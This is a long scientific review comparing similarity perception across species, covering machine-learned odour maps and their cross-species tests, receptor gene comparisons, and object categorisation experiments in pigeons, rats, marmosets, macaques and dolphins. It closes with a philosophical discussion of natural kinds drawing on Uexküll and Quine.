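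The relationship is modest, as the pooled test statistic implies that the two measures share about 15 per cent of their variance. The researchers treated some 240 measurements as separate observations, but these came from just 19 odours. For the first experiment, the reported statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, not the printed "p<.003". Haddad and colleagues provide stronger support for a common axis. They reanalysed twelve sets of recordings from seven species and found that the main axis of neural activity was often one associated with how pleasant people find an odour, according to *Shapley fields reveal mosaic chemotopic organization in the mouse olfactory bulb* (Milićević, Burton and colleagues, 2026).

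Preference is a poor guide to similarity in smell, as it is in bees' colour vision, so the mouse results suggest at most that the two species share one dimension of their odour spaces.

Mice and humans have different odour receptors, which could lead them to perceive some odours differently. *A Framework for Exploring Functional Variability in Olfactory Receptor Genes* (Man, Willhite and colleagues, 2007) compared 402 intact human receptor genes with 1,039 from the mouse. Counts vary between studies with the criteria for an intact gene. Humans have roughly 900 olfactory receptor genes in total, but mutations have disabled more than half of them, compared with only a fifth in the mouse.

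To find out what the intact receptors might detect, Man and colleagues looked at 22 positions in each protein that probably touch the odour molecule. They described the amino acid at each position by its composition, polarity and volume, which gave every receptor 66 coordinates. They then grouped receptors with similar coordinates. The human and mouse receptors largely overlapped. Of 258 groups, 36 contained only mouse receptors and 5 only human ones. Mice have many more receptors, so the number of mouse-only groups was not clearly higher than expected by chance.

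Man and colleagues' comparison of odour receptors suggests that mice and people can detect most of the same odours, though mice may detect some at lower concentrations or distinguish them more finely. Isovaleric acid supports this. Twelve mouse receptor genes lie in the stretches of DNA responsible for detecting it, and their full sequences place them in families that people lack. Yet people can smell isovaleric acid at fairly low concentrations. When Man and colleagues compared only the probable binding sites, several human receptors grouped with the twelve. They could not test their predictions on actual receptors, and they point out that the 22 positions they used as the binding site were also predicted.

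### A map learned from human descriptions

A computer might learn from examples which properties of a molecule matter to the nose, even if nobody can say what they are. Brian Lee and colleagues took this approach in the principal odour map, published in 2023. They used a graph neural network, which represents a molecule as a graph whose points are atoms and whose lines are bonds. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* (Qian, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes the design in detail.

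The network was trained on about 5,000 molecules that people had described with 138 labels such as "fruity" and "spicy". Most of this information comes from two collections, GoodScents and Leffingwell. The network starts with a list of numbers describing each atom and adjusts the list twice, according to the atoms bonded to that atom. It then combines the lists for all the atoms and passes the result through several more layers. The last of these has 256 units, which the network uses to predict which labels apply. During training, the network changes its weights to reduce its errors.

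The map consists of those 256 units, and their activities give each molecule's position in it. To measure the distance between two molecules, Qian and colleagues subtract each unit's average activity, correlate the two lists of 256 numbers and subtract the correlation from 1. Since the network has to predict the labels from these activities, it tends to place molecules with the same labels close together, even if their structures differ.

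Lee and colleagues tested the model on new molecules against a trained human panel. The model's descriptions were closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's were. This standard is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose five people rate a smell's fruitiness as 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The average is 4, and the median person is 2 points away from it. A model that answers 5 beats four of the five, though it is no better at predicting what any one of them smells. Mascart and colleagues found a similar but small effect in written descriptions. The average of two descriptions of a molecule resembled a third slightly more than a single description did (0.61 against 0.58, where 1 is identical). The panel test is still good evidence that the map captures what people broadly agree on, because the model predicted the panel's average from molecular structure alone.

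### From human labels to other species

Qian and colleagues tested whether a map built from human descriptions of odours could also predict how other animals respond to them. They collected 16 sets of measurements from nine species, including how strongly receptors of the malaria mosquito respond to odours, whether fruit flies approach or avoid them in a maze, and which neurons they activate in mice. For each set, they trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict the measurements from a molecule's position in the map. For comparison, they did the same using standard chemical descriptions of the molecules.

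The map did as well as or better than the chemical descriptions on nearly all the smell data, including the insect data. It had no consistent advantage in predicting properties unrelated to smell, such as drug side effects, and it did significantly worse for receptors of the kind that detect chemicals in the gut. So the map seems to capture information specific to smell rather than just describe molecules better in general. Qian and colleagues infer that the olfactory *Umwelt* may be more similar across species than researchers had thought.

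The main test shows that the map contains information relevant to many species, but not that those species find the same odours similar, because the researchers fitted a separate model to each set of data. A random forest can base its predictions on the few units that matter for a mosquito. Suppose odours A and B are close in the full map and C is far away, but the mosquito's response depends on one unit, which has the same value for A and C but not for B. The forest will predict the mosquito's responses well, yet to the mosquito A will resemble C more than B. The researchers tested similarity more directly for one set of data, recordings from the piriform cortex of mice, by comparing distances in the map with distances between patterns of neural activity, but this test covers only one species.

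### Metabolism as the source of the map

Qian and colleagues looked to the origin of odours to explain why one map should work for so many animals. Most natural odours are products of metabolism, the chemical reactions that keep organisms alive, and almost any animal benefits from knowing whether fruit is ripe or meat is rotting. If smell evolved to detect such states, molecules only a few metabolic reactions apart should smell alike.

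The researchers took reactions from MetaCyc, a database of metabolic pathways, for 17 species from four kingdoms of life. The metabolic distance between two molecules is the smallest number of reactions that turns one into the other. They sampled 50 pairs of odorous molecules at each metabolic distance from 1 to 12 and compared it with the pair's distance in the odour map. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for two measures of structural difference. The map left about 14 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 36 per cent for the better structural measure. It helped most where a single reaction changes a molecule's structure drastically but leaves its smell much the same.

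The researchers also examined 63 routes along pathways and found that most were straighter in the map than in a space based on structure. They measured the smoothness of a route from A to D through an intermediate product B by dividing the direct distance from A to D by the length of the route. If the direct distance is 4 and the two legs are 2 and 3, the smoothness is 0.8. A perfectly straight route scores 1.

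A third test used 214 molecules found in 303 essential oils. Molecules from the same oil were closer together in the map than random pairs, and this effect was about twice as large as with structural measures. Two molecules from orange oil, for example, have very different structures but derive from the same precursor.

Christine Chee-Ruiter proposed a link between odour similarity and metabolism more than twenty years before the machine-learned map. Her work showed that some compounds linked to decay smell fruity when dilute and sulphurous when concentrated. It also showed that people adapted to the floral compound *cis*-jasmone become less sensitive to compounds that are close to it in metabolism but not in structure. This second result is valuable because it does not depend on how people describe odours.

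The map's distances depend on the words people use to describe odours, and this could explain part of the evidence. Labels like "fruity" name the sources of odours. If people describe two molecules from oranges with the same word because both remind them of oranges, the network will place them close together. Molecules that occur together could therefore be neighbours in the map even if no other animal finds them similar. The sampling may also have inflated the correlation. Pairs one or two reactions apart are far more common than distant pairs, but the researchers gave every distance equal weight, which spreads the data over a wider range and tends to raise a correlation.

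Qian and colleagues expect exceptions. A single reaction may sometimes change a smell completely, and they suggest that such cases could mark the boundaries between large innate categories. Animals that live on unusual food might also represent its odours in ways that human descriptions would not predict. This is in effect the local-tuning view applied to smell, and their 16 data sets were not designed to test it.

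### Comparing odour maps

Some other odour maps use different information. *DeepNose* predicts odour words from a molecule's three-dimensional shape instead of its graph of bonds. Agreement between such maps would be weak evidence that they describe human smell if it came only from their methods, so Mascart and colleagues compared six maps. One came from DeepNose and one from an open copy of the principal odour map. Two came from language models that the researchers had adapted to written descriptions of odours, so that descriptions of the same molecule had similar positions. The last two arranged the labels in the GoodScents and Leffingwell collections without a neural network.

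For each pair of maps, the researchers used 80 per cent of the molecules to fit a linear formula that converts positions in one map into positions in the other, then tested it on the rest. Positions in DeepNose predicted those in the principal odour map with a correlation of 0.85. The two language models predicted the two label maps with correlations between 0.62 and 0.72.

The maps do agree, but they are not independent. The principal odour map was learned from the GoodScents and Leffingwell collections, and the written descriptions come from those two collections and a third, so the maps should resemble each other because they draw on the same people's judgements. The comparison does show that the choice of network matters little, which is reassuring about the method but is not evidence either way about other species.

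DeepNose and the principal odour map shared the equivalent of about 21 dimensions, whereas estimates from human profiles give six to ten. Both figures can be right, because the comparison of maps counts straight axes, and a curved surface with six dimensions may need many more than six of them. A circle, for example, has one dimension, since a single number gives a position on it, but it needs a plane with two axes to hold it.

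### Human-trained maps and the mouse brain

Mascart and colleagues also aligned mouse brain activity with human language. They used recordings from the olfactory bulbs of two mice for 59 odours that people had described in writing. For each odour, they found the transformation that best fitted the mouse patterns for the other 58 to the positions of the human descriptions, then used it to predict the position of the description they had left out. A language model turned the predicted position into words.

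When the smaller of two language models scored the descriptions, those generated from mouse activity had a similarity of 0.43 to the human ones, compared with 0.58 between two people's descriptions of the same molecule and 0.25 by chance. With the larger model, the figures were 0.36, 0.55 and 0.14. In both cases, the mouse-derived descriptions were a little over halfway from chance to human agreement. Because the transformation mostly preserves the arrangement of the mouse patterns, these results are better evidence of a shared similarity space than predictions from a flexible model fitted to each species. They do not show how much of the shared arrangement goes beyond simple chemistry, such as all acids lying close together.

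Milićević and colleagues addressed that question by comparing two ways of describing a molecule. One was a standard list of structural features from PubChem, a public chemical database. The other came from a graph neural network trained on human odour labels, with the same design as in earlier work on odour maps. They recorded from the upper surface of the olfactory bulb in three anaesthetised mice, again with 59 odours, and trained random forests to predict which glomeruli each odour would activate.

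The features learned from people did only as well as the chemical list. Qian and colleagues had found the same in the olfactory bulb, but in the piriform cortex, a later stage of processing, their map did better than chemical features. The bulb may represent mostly chemistry, and groupings like those in human descriptions may appear only deeper in the brain. The evidence for this is still slight, since it comes from a few sets of recordings made with different methods.

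The human-trained features revealed some structure that was less clear in the chemical list. Milićević and colleagues calculated how much each feature contributed to the prediction for each glomerulus. The main pattern among the learned features had a correlation of 0.88 with the number of acids each glomerulus responded to, and most of the other leading patterns each corresponded to a single chemical class. Their best models used the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.3 dimensions, so chain length alone cannot explain how these glomeruli respond. This range is not an estimate for the mouse's whole odour space, because the recordings covered only about a tenth of the mouse's glomerular types and most chemical classes were represented by five odours or fewer.

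### Mixtures

Animals almost never smell one kind of molecule at a time, so a map of single molecules needs a rule for combining them. A deep-learning model called POMMix starts from the principal odour map and learns how the molecules in a mixture affect one another. Dong, Wang and Tewari (2026) asked whether predicting the similarity of mixtures requires such a complex model in *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models*. Their test data were 865 pairs of mixtures that people had judged for similarity, including the 260 pairs from the trillion-odours experiment.

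Dong and colleagues summarised each mixture by the mean, variance, maximum and minimum of its molecules' values on each coordinate of the map. They then trained a standard method based on decision trees to predict the human judgements from the sum, product and absolute difference of each pair's summaries. If two mixtures have means of 0.2 and 0.7 on some coordinate, the inputs include the difference of 0.5, so the method does not have to calculate it.

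| Model | Correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, ordinary chemical descriptors, each mixture summarised separately | 0.491 |
| Decision trees, odour map, each mixture summarised separately | 0.509 |
| POMMix | 0.779 |
| Decision trees, odour map, with sums, products and differences | 0.786 |

The gap between the last two is too small to matter, and POMMix ranked the pairs more accurately. The large gain came from giving the model the differences between mixtures, while replacing ordinary chemical descriptors with the map raised the correlation by only about 0.02. The main benchmark has no version that calculates differences from ordinary descriptors, so it is unclear how much of the final score depends on the map.

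All these scores come from random divisions of the same 865 pairs, so a molecule in the test mixtures may also have appeared in training. Dong and colleagues have not yet tested their method on mixtures of molecules absent from its training data, the kind of mixture an animal might smell in a new place.

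## Object categories in pigeons, rats, monkeys and humans

It is hard to find the properties that order odours, whereas objects have too many properties by which they could be grouped. A flamingo, for example, is a bird, is pink and can fly. Wang (2026), in *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, describes a learner who has to put a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. Both "bird versus fish" and "flies versus swims" fit these examples. A penguin distinguishes the two rules, because it belongs with the flamingo under the first and with the tuna under the second. Researchers therefore test what an animal has learned by seeing how it groups new images.

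Two animals can be equally accurate, even on new images, while using different rules. Suppose each sorts 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they should both fail on about 4 images. If they follow the same rule, they may fail on the same 20. The strongest comparisons between species are therefore based on which images each one gets wrong.

### What pigeons learn from photographs

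In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking a key when a photograph contained people, but not when it didn't. The birds then sorted photographs they had never seen. Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that an animal "readily forms a broad and complex concept" when a situation demands one.

Pusch, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, define a concept more strictly. Members of a perceptual category share visible features, while members of a concept need not look alike and may belong together because they have the same consequences. By this definition, the 1964 experiment demonstrates only a perceptual category. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* raises the same doubt about early work on macaques, because the pictures within each category, such as people, monkeys or the letter A, look so alike that sorting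 them may require no abstraction.

Edward Wasserman and colleagues gave pigeons several keys, one for each kind of object. The birds learned to sort photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs at the same time, and did only slightly worse with new photographs than with familiar ones. They could also memorise groups of photographs assigned to keys at random, but learned these much more slowly, so real categories are easier for them than arbitrary ones.

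*Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) describes a further experiment in which a photograph's category was not enough to determine the rewarded response. The researchers split the photographs of one category between two keys and those of another between two other keys. A bird that guesses is right 25 per cent of the time. A bird that has learned only which two keys go with each category is right 50 per cent of the time, and only one that memorises each photograph can do better. The pigeons learned the categories first and the individual photographs later. In a version with a single key, they at first pecked as much at photographs that never brought food as at rewarded ones from the same category.

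Pigeons can also learn broader groups, for example by pecking one key for flowers and people and another for cars and chairs. Wasserman and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to estimate how similar the four kinds looked to the birds. These estimates predicted when the broad grouping would be easier to learn than the narrow one, so resemblance may account for much of this ability too.

The best evidence that pigeons form concepts comes from experiments with kinds of object that do not look alike. After pigeons learned to give the same response to two such kinds, what they later learned about one carried over to the other. This also happens with arbitrary sets of pictures, so it shows that pigeons can link dissimilar things when trained to, but not whether they would do so without that training.

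Soto and Wasserman suggest that primates have a special ability to learn categories by rule. Pigeons shown discs whose stripes varied in width and tilt learned a category defined by one of these dimensions no faster than one that required both (*Categorization*). Pigeons also tolerate changes in an object's size or viewpoint less well than people do. A pigeon may therefore sort photographs into the same categories as a person without using the same rule.

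### Rats and the images a network chose

In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023) used an artificial neural network to find images that would expose such differences. They trained 11 rats to touch a picture of an object with a concave body and three spheres in a horizontal row, and to avoid one with a convex body and the spheres on a diagonal. They then rotated, shrank, moved and relit the objects. On these new images the rats received food in a random 80 per cent of trials, so they could not learn the right answers from the rewards. The rats averaged 62 per cent correct across the tests, and 45 people doing the same task online averaged 94 per cent.

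The network, AlexNet, processes an image in a series of layers. The early layers respond to simple local patterns and the later ones to more complex combinations. The researchers picked some image pairs that the later layers could tell apart but the early layers could not, and other pairs for which the reverse was true. The rats scored 56 per cent on the first set and 65 per cent on the second. People did better on the first set, so the two species seem to rely on different levels of visual processing.

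Rats and people also differed in which of the 287 image pairs they found difficult. Their scores correlated at only 0.18. Measurement noise limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.60. Rats' scores correlated with differences in brightness (0.39) and with pixel-by-pixel similarity (0.34). For people, these correlations were −0.12 and 0.12.

The rats cannot have relied on brightness alone, since during training they chose correctly in 68 per cent of trials when the objects differed only in the arrangement of the spheres. All the network's layers together explained only 10 per cent of the variation in the rats' scores and 25 per cent in people's. The result is better evidence that the species use different strategies than of what those strategies are.

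A simple computer program can show that a task is easier than it seems. In an earlier experiment, rats had learned to recognise two objects at new sizes and angles, which seemed to require sophisticated vision. Kell, Bokor and colleagues (2022), in *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques*, gave the same images to marmosets, monkeys of about a rat's size. The marmosets scored 93 per cent and the rats had scored 71, but a simple program that used only the raw pixels scored 97.5. The task therefore did not require an animal to recognise objects in any deep sense.

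### Which images monkeys and people find hard

Kell and colleagues then used a task on which the pixel program performed near chance. Five marmosets and seven people saw 400 images of four objects, such as a camel or a wrench, at varied sizes, positions and angles on natural backgrounds. Each image appeared briefly, and they then chose which of two objects it had shown. The people averaged 94 per cent correct and the marmosets 80 per cent.

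The researchers scored each image by d′, a measure of how well an observer distinguishes the right object from the alternatives, then subtracted the average score for that object. If camel images average 2.0 and one scores 1.2, that image gets −0.8. The adjusted score reflects how hard an image is compared with others of the same object, and largely removes the effect of overall differences in skill or attention.

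The macaque data come from *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018), which used the same images. The table gives the correlations between the image scores.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One person and another | 0.88 |
| Marmosets and macaques | 0.80 |
| Macaques and people | 0.77 |
| Marmosets and people | 0.73 |
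| AlexNet and people | 0.52 |

The monkeys thus found much the same images difficult as people did, although a marmoset's brain weighs about 8 grams and a person's about 1,500. Kell and colleagues point out that AlexNet did the task as well as the marmosets but agreed with people much less. This is a good argument that the agreement between monkeys and people isn't only due to some images being harder for any observer. Such images may still explain part of it, because AlexNet's correlation with people was 0.52, which is substantial for a system that shares no ancestor with them.

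### Simple shapes seen by dolphins, chimpanzees and people

Tomonaga, Uwano and Saito (2014), in *How dolphins see the world*, used nine outline shapes, including a circle, a triangle, a D, a U, an H and an X. Three bottlenose dolphins at an aquarium in Nagoya touched a sample shape made of yellow plastic tubing, then picked its match from two alternatives. Seven chimpanzees did the same with photographs of the shapes on a touchscreen. The researchers used the errors for each of the 36 possible pairs to measure similarity and drew a map for each species by multidimensional scaling. Twenty people rated how similar the shapes looked rather than matching them.

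Dolphins and chimpanzees both grouped the circle, the D and the rectangle together. Chimpanzees also put the X with the open shapes, U and H, but dolphins did not. Across all pairs of shapes, the similarities correlated at 0.67 between dolphins and chimpanzees, 0.47 between chimpanzees and people, and 0.38 between dolphins and people. In an earlier experiment with letters, the correlation between pigeons and people was 0.68.

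Tomonaga and colleagues conclude that the three mammals see the visual world in fundamentally similar ways. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine shapes and a correlation of 0.38 between dolphins and people, which means the two share about 14 per cent of the variation. The human correlations may be weak partly because people rated the shapes while the animals matched them, and because the shapes people saw were 30 to 40 per cent smaller in visual angle. Correlations between individual dolphins were only 0.40 to 0.52, so a single animal's errors were noisy and the species averages are more reliable.

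### Categories that monkeys can and cannot learn

Species that agree on outlines and single objects may still disagree on broader groups. Mur and colleagues report that the inferior temporal cortex of both monkeys and people separates animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies, but that people's judgements also emphasise divisions of their own. They suggest that this region evolved to detect features that matter to the survival of all primates, and that other brain systems add divisions particular to a species. If so, monkeys should learn some human categories easily and fail to learn others.

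In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), three macaques completed more than ten sorting tasks over about 315,000 trials, dragging each image on a touchscreen into one of two boxes for juice. In the first task, they sorted animate from inanimate things. They chose almost at random on the first day and reached 85 to 90 per cent correct by the third, by which time they had seen each of about 100 training images 10 to 20 times. People needed only 20 to 30 trials.

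In three of the tasks, the monkeys trained on 100 images and were then tested on between 1,500 and 3,600 new ones, many showing kinds of object absent from training. They sorted 75 to 93 per cent correctly. They also succeeded with cartoons, silhouettes and greyscale pictures, so they were not relying on colour, fur or facial detail alone. Their accuracy fell to chance on images that kept only the texture of the originals.

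The monkeys found arbitrary groups much harder to learn. In one control task, the researchers assigned 48 images to each box at random. In another, they assigned 16 kinds of object to each box, so apples and horses might belong together. The monkeys improved slowly at both, and in the second they generalized to new pictures of the same kinds less well than in the main tasks. Like pigeons, monkeys learn groups most easily when the members have something in common.

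The monkeys learned to separate large objects from small ones and indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but not Eastern objects from Western ones, or things related to fire from things related to water. People sorted all of these almost perfectly. Monkeys can still learn some categories with a cultural origin. In *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques*, macaques and people sorted four categories of paintings, and neither species was consistently better. A painting's style is visible in the picture, whereas a person may group a fire extinguisher with a candle because of what they know about both.

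Zhang and colleagues then compared how well people, monkeys and a range of neural networks did on each new image across all the tasks. The monkeys' pattern of results was most like that of networks trained on images without language, while people's was most like that of networks trained to match images with text, such as CLIP. ResNet-50, which was trained without language, also did poorly on the tasks the monkeys failed.

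The contrast suggests that language or cultural knowledge shapes people's categories, but the networks differ in more than language. CLIP learned from a very large and varied collection of web images, which may explain part of its resemblance to people. Some of the networks without language had learned to sort photographs into categories that people had named, so human concepts influenced them too. The monkeys may have failed because they had never seen most of the objects in use. Wang asks whether monkeys raised with richer experience would learn the cultural rules.

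Success on the same task does not prove that monkeys and people use the same rule. Zhang and colleagues found that images that were hard for monkeys tended to be hard for people too, but a peer reviewer thought it unclear what made them hard and whether the two species were applying the same rules. The researchers plan to check whether the images that monkeys consistently get wrong also slow people down. Macaques did not share people's colour categories, despite having nearly the same cones, so good agreement on one kind of category may not extend to another.

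### Better networks and the monkey's visual cortex

Even the network closest to monkeys among the models tested may still be far from them. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) measured this gap using neural recordings from two macaques that had looked at 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. The recordings included 100 neurons per monkey from the inferior temporal cortex and V4, an area that feeds into it.

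For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, a computer finds the direction in the space of neural responses that best separates them. Each image has a position along that direction, and a car near the plane end is hard to classify. Correlating the positions of the same images in two brains, or in a brain and a network, indicates whether the same cars are easy to classify in both and the same cars are plane-like. Differences in neural activity that don't help to separate the categories don't affect the result.

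The two monkeys correlated with each other at 0.57, while 43 networks correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 on average. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds, tended to agree with the monkeys less, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and agreement. Another 13 networks, trained on larger or more varied collections, agreed with the monkeys even less, at 0.24. Learning to name photographs better therefore does not seem to make a network sort them more as a monkey's cortex does.

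The sample of two monkeys and 200 neurons is small, and the animals made no choices, so a computer had to infer their "decisions" from the neurons. Other measures also give different answers. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), a comparison with human brain scans, the networks that best matched the visual cortex also best matched one another, and networks that were more accurate on ImageNet matched one another more closely. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that the best networks predict one person's brain activity as well as another person's brain does, when a fitted formula translates between them. Such a formula can hide differences in what a network treats as similar, as could the flexible models fitted to each species' responses to odours. The stricter measure used with the monkeys is more informative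 about categories, but researchers have not yet repeated it with more animals.

### Shared images or shared ancestors

Two animals may agree on categories because the images themselves fall into groups, or because the animals inherited the same way of seeing. Pigeons and monkeys learn real categories more easily than random ones, which supports the first explanation. In *Curvilinear features are important for animate/inanimate categorization in macaques*, Yetter, Robert and colleagues (2021) found that macaques with minimal training accurately sorted 1,000 new images as animate or inanimate, and that curved features, as opposed to straight ones, helped them do it. An animal that noticed curvature could make this division without any idea of what is alive. Zhang's silhouettes do not rule out this cue, because a silhouette keeps its curved outline.

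Ancestry better explains the finer agreement about individual images. Squaring the correlations in Kell's table gives the share of variation in image difficulty for people that each comparison accounts for, about 27 per cent for AlexNet and 53 per cent for marmosets. The difference may roughly indicate the contribution of the visual system that monkeys and people inherited, although a single network is a poor estimate of how much agreement the images alone would produce.

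However, agreement between species does not simply depend on how closely they are related. Macaques are more closely related to people than to marmosets, yet the two monkeys agreed with each other slightly more than either did with people. Chimpanzees matched dolphins better than they matched people, perhaps because the people had a different task. Rats are more closely related to people than pigeons are, but rats and people find different images hard, and rats have much coarser eyesight. Rats can resolve about 1 cycle of a striped pattern per degree of visual angle, compared with 30 for marmosets and 60 for people.

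Pigeons and networks are also imperfect tests of the first explanation, because neither is fully independent of primates. Soto and Wasserman propose that all vertebrates share core mechanisms for object recognition, including a way of learning from errors that depends on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. If they are right, some of the agreement between pigeons and people comes from shared ancestry. The networks' design draws on primate vision, and they learned from photographs that people chose to take. An animal such as the octopus, whose eyes and large brain evolved separately from those of vertebrates, would be a better test if it could learn the same tasks.

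## What the differences between species show about natural kinds

Uexküll's best-known example of an *Umwelt* is the tick's. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he describes how a mated female, who has no eyes, finds her way up a twig by sensing light through her skin and waits for a mammal. When one passes below, butyric acid from its skin glands makes her let go. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way to a spot with little hair and bores in. He adds that she will then suck up any liquid at the right temperature, even if it is not blood.

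A deer and a dog must seem very similar to a tick, because both are warm and give off butyric acid. A person would say that a deer looks much more like a life-size model of a deer than like a dog, but the tick would ignore the model. According to Chittka and Brockmann, Uexküll held that the world an animal perceives is a product of the sense organs its species evolved, not an accurate copy of the physical world.

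### Quine's innate spacing of qualities

Quine approached the topic of similarity through a puzzle about induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to green things examined before some future date and to blue things not examined before it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green.

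Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, attributes to people an "innate flair" for natural kinds. Green things seem more alike to people than grue things do. No animal could learn from experience without some standard of similarity. A pigeon that finds food behind a red key can learn from this only if another red key seems more like the first than a blue key does. At least part of the standard must therefore exist before any learning, and Quine calls it an innate spacing of qualities.

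Quine explains the fit between the sense of similarity and the world by natural selection, since animals that keep forming wrong expectations tend to die before they breed. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he attributes this sense to selection only insofar as it fits nature's regularities well enough to give "reasonable success in our primitive inductions".

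Colour shows how limited that success can be. "Color is king in our innate quality space," Quine writes in a line Khalidi quotes in *Naturalizing Kinds*, "but undistinguished in cosmic circles." A tomato, a brick and a red car have little in common besides their colour, so the group is of little use in physics. Quine argues that colour matters to people because it helps them find food. Someone who learns that the red berries on a bush are sweet and the green ones sour can predict the taste of the rest. As the sciences mature, they replace colour with other standards of similarity. Chemists compare molecules, and biologists compare ancestry or genes.

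This account says that selection fits perceived similarity both to a way of life and to real regularities, so supporters of both the local-tuning and the shared-kinds view can cite it. Choosing between them requires a test of when a grouping is a natural kind. Khalidi takes his test from John Stuart Mill, who criticised Linnaeus for classifying plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers, since plants with the same number often have little else in common. By this test, members of a natural kind should share several important properties that do not all follow trivially from one of them.

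### The argument from divergence

The case for local tuning often rests on an argument like this:

1. Similarity spaces differ between species.
2. The differences follow each species' own tasks.
3. If similarity spaces tracked kinds that exist for every species, they would agree.
4. So each species' similarity space is tuned to its own needs and does not track shared kinds.

The table sets out what the evidence from ten cases says about each claim.

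| Case | What differs | What agrees | Best explanation of the difference or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees and flowers | Bees see ultraviolet and lack a red receptor | Bees and hunting wasps have nearly the same receptors | Ancestry |
| Birds and plumage | A fourth cone adds colours people cannot see | The cones are evenly spaced in both groups of birds | Ancestry for the fourth cone; unknown for the switch from violet to ultraviolet |
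| Primates and food | Some monkeys have two cone types, others three | Howlers and Old World monkeys have similar cone peaks | Probably task, limited by the few mutations available |
| Mantis shrimps | Twelve receptor types but coarse discrimination | They probably compare receptors in pairs | Undecided |
| Cichlid fish | Opsins vary with depth and lake | Species at similar depths tend to share opsin alleles | Ambient light; perhaps diet in Lake Malawi |
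| Colour categories | Zebra finches have an orange–red boundary that Bengalese finches seem to lack | People and macaques share a warm–cool division | Perhaps task in finches and language in people |
| Echolocation | Air-filled and water-filled pipes look alike but sound different | Dolphins match shapes across echo and sight | Physics of sound |
| Electric sense | Copper and plastic have opposite images, whatever their colour | Larvae, plants and fish fall into separate groups | Physics of the field; task for the preference for midge larvae |
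| Smell | Insects and mammals have unrelated receptors | Ants, bees and rats arrange simple odours similarly | Chemistry of the odours |
| Object categories | Rats and people find different images hard | Monkeys and people find similar images hard | Ancestry, and resemblances among the images |

### Missing information and real disagreement

Similarity spaces differ between species in two ways. Suppose a person's colour space has a red–green axis and a blue–yellow axis, with positions given in that order. A leaf lies at (0, 0), a yellower leaf at (0, 2) and a tiger at (3, 0). For the person, the first leaf is 2 units from the yellower leaf and 3 from the tiger. A deer probably has no red–green axis, so for the deer the first leaf is still 2 units from the yellower leaf but 0 from the tiger.

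People and deer rank these similarities in opposite orders because deer lack a distinction that people can make, not because deer have found something that tigers and leaves have in common. Much of the difference between dichromats and trichromats, or between people and birds, arises in the same way. Such differences show what information an animal receives, but they provide little evidence about which natural kinds exist.

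Bees and people differ more deeply, because each can distinguish things the other confuses. Bees should be able to distinguish some flowers that all look yellow to people, and people distinguish oranges and reds better than bees do. Neither colour space is a reduced version of the other, so at least this case supports the argument's first claim.

### Tasks and other causes

For some of the best-studied receptors, the differences between species do not follow the species' tasks. Bee receptors suit flowers well, but hunting wasps have almost the same ones, so a sense organ can suit a task it did not evolve for. Similarly, birds' four cone types evolved before the colourful feathers they now help birds to judge.

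Other differences come from an animal's surroundings, as with the rod pigments of deep-water cichlids, or from the physics of the signals, as when copper and plastic produce opposite electric images.

Species perceive similarity differently partly because they face different tasks. Warren (2021) reports in *Information Is Where You Find It* that species of mormyrid, the African family of electric fish, can detect different ranges of capacitance, and that each range matches the objects in the species' habitat. This is better evidence than most because the species inherited the same kind of sense organ and differ in how they have adjusted it. It is still a correlation, and the fish might acquire some of the match through experience.

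Another difficulty is that biologists can nearly always find a task to explain a perceptual trait after the fact. They have proposed fruit, young leaves and blushing skin as reasons for the third primate cone. A prediction made in advance is a stricter test, and the one Whitney and colleagues tested on bees, hummingbirds and their flowers failed. Chittka and Brockmann suggest comparing the perceptual maps of related species that live in different environments. This would reduce the influence of ancestry, but researchers would also have to separate an animal's task from the light it lives in. The two finches come closest to such a comparison, but they are only two species.

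### Features and the objects they pick out

Two animals can arrange their sensations quite differently and still agree about which things belong together. The third claim, that similarity spaces would agree if they tracked shared kinds, confuses the features an animal uses with the objects it picks out by them. Uexküll's tick responds to an acid, warmth and the feel of hair. No zoologist defines mammals by these features, but in a meadow they lead the tick to mammals. In a capuchin troop, a trichromat may find a fig by its redness and a dichromat by its darkness or smell, yet both end up eating figs.

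Macaques have nearly the same cones as people but do not share people's colour categories. Two species can therefore perceive similar features and still group things differently, so comparing their receptors or colour distances can't settle whether they recognise the same kinds.

The shared-kinds view predicts only that species will tend to draw the same boundaries among the things that matter to both of them. It does not require every species to notice every kind. A tick gains nothing by telling spruces from beeches, though a bat might. This prediction is harder to test than one of general agreement, because researchers must first establish what matters to each species.

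An animal can also pick out the members of a natural kind without recognising the kind. The tick does nothing with mammals except feed on them. By the test that Khalidi draws from Mill, a kind should support many predictions, and the tick seems to make only one. Young ticks of the most common European species also feed on birds and lizards, so the group is less tidy than Uexküll's story suggests. An animal would give better evidence of recognising a kind if it learned something new about one member and extended it to members that look, sound or smell different. Pigeons do this after training, but they also do it with arbitrary sets of pictures.

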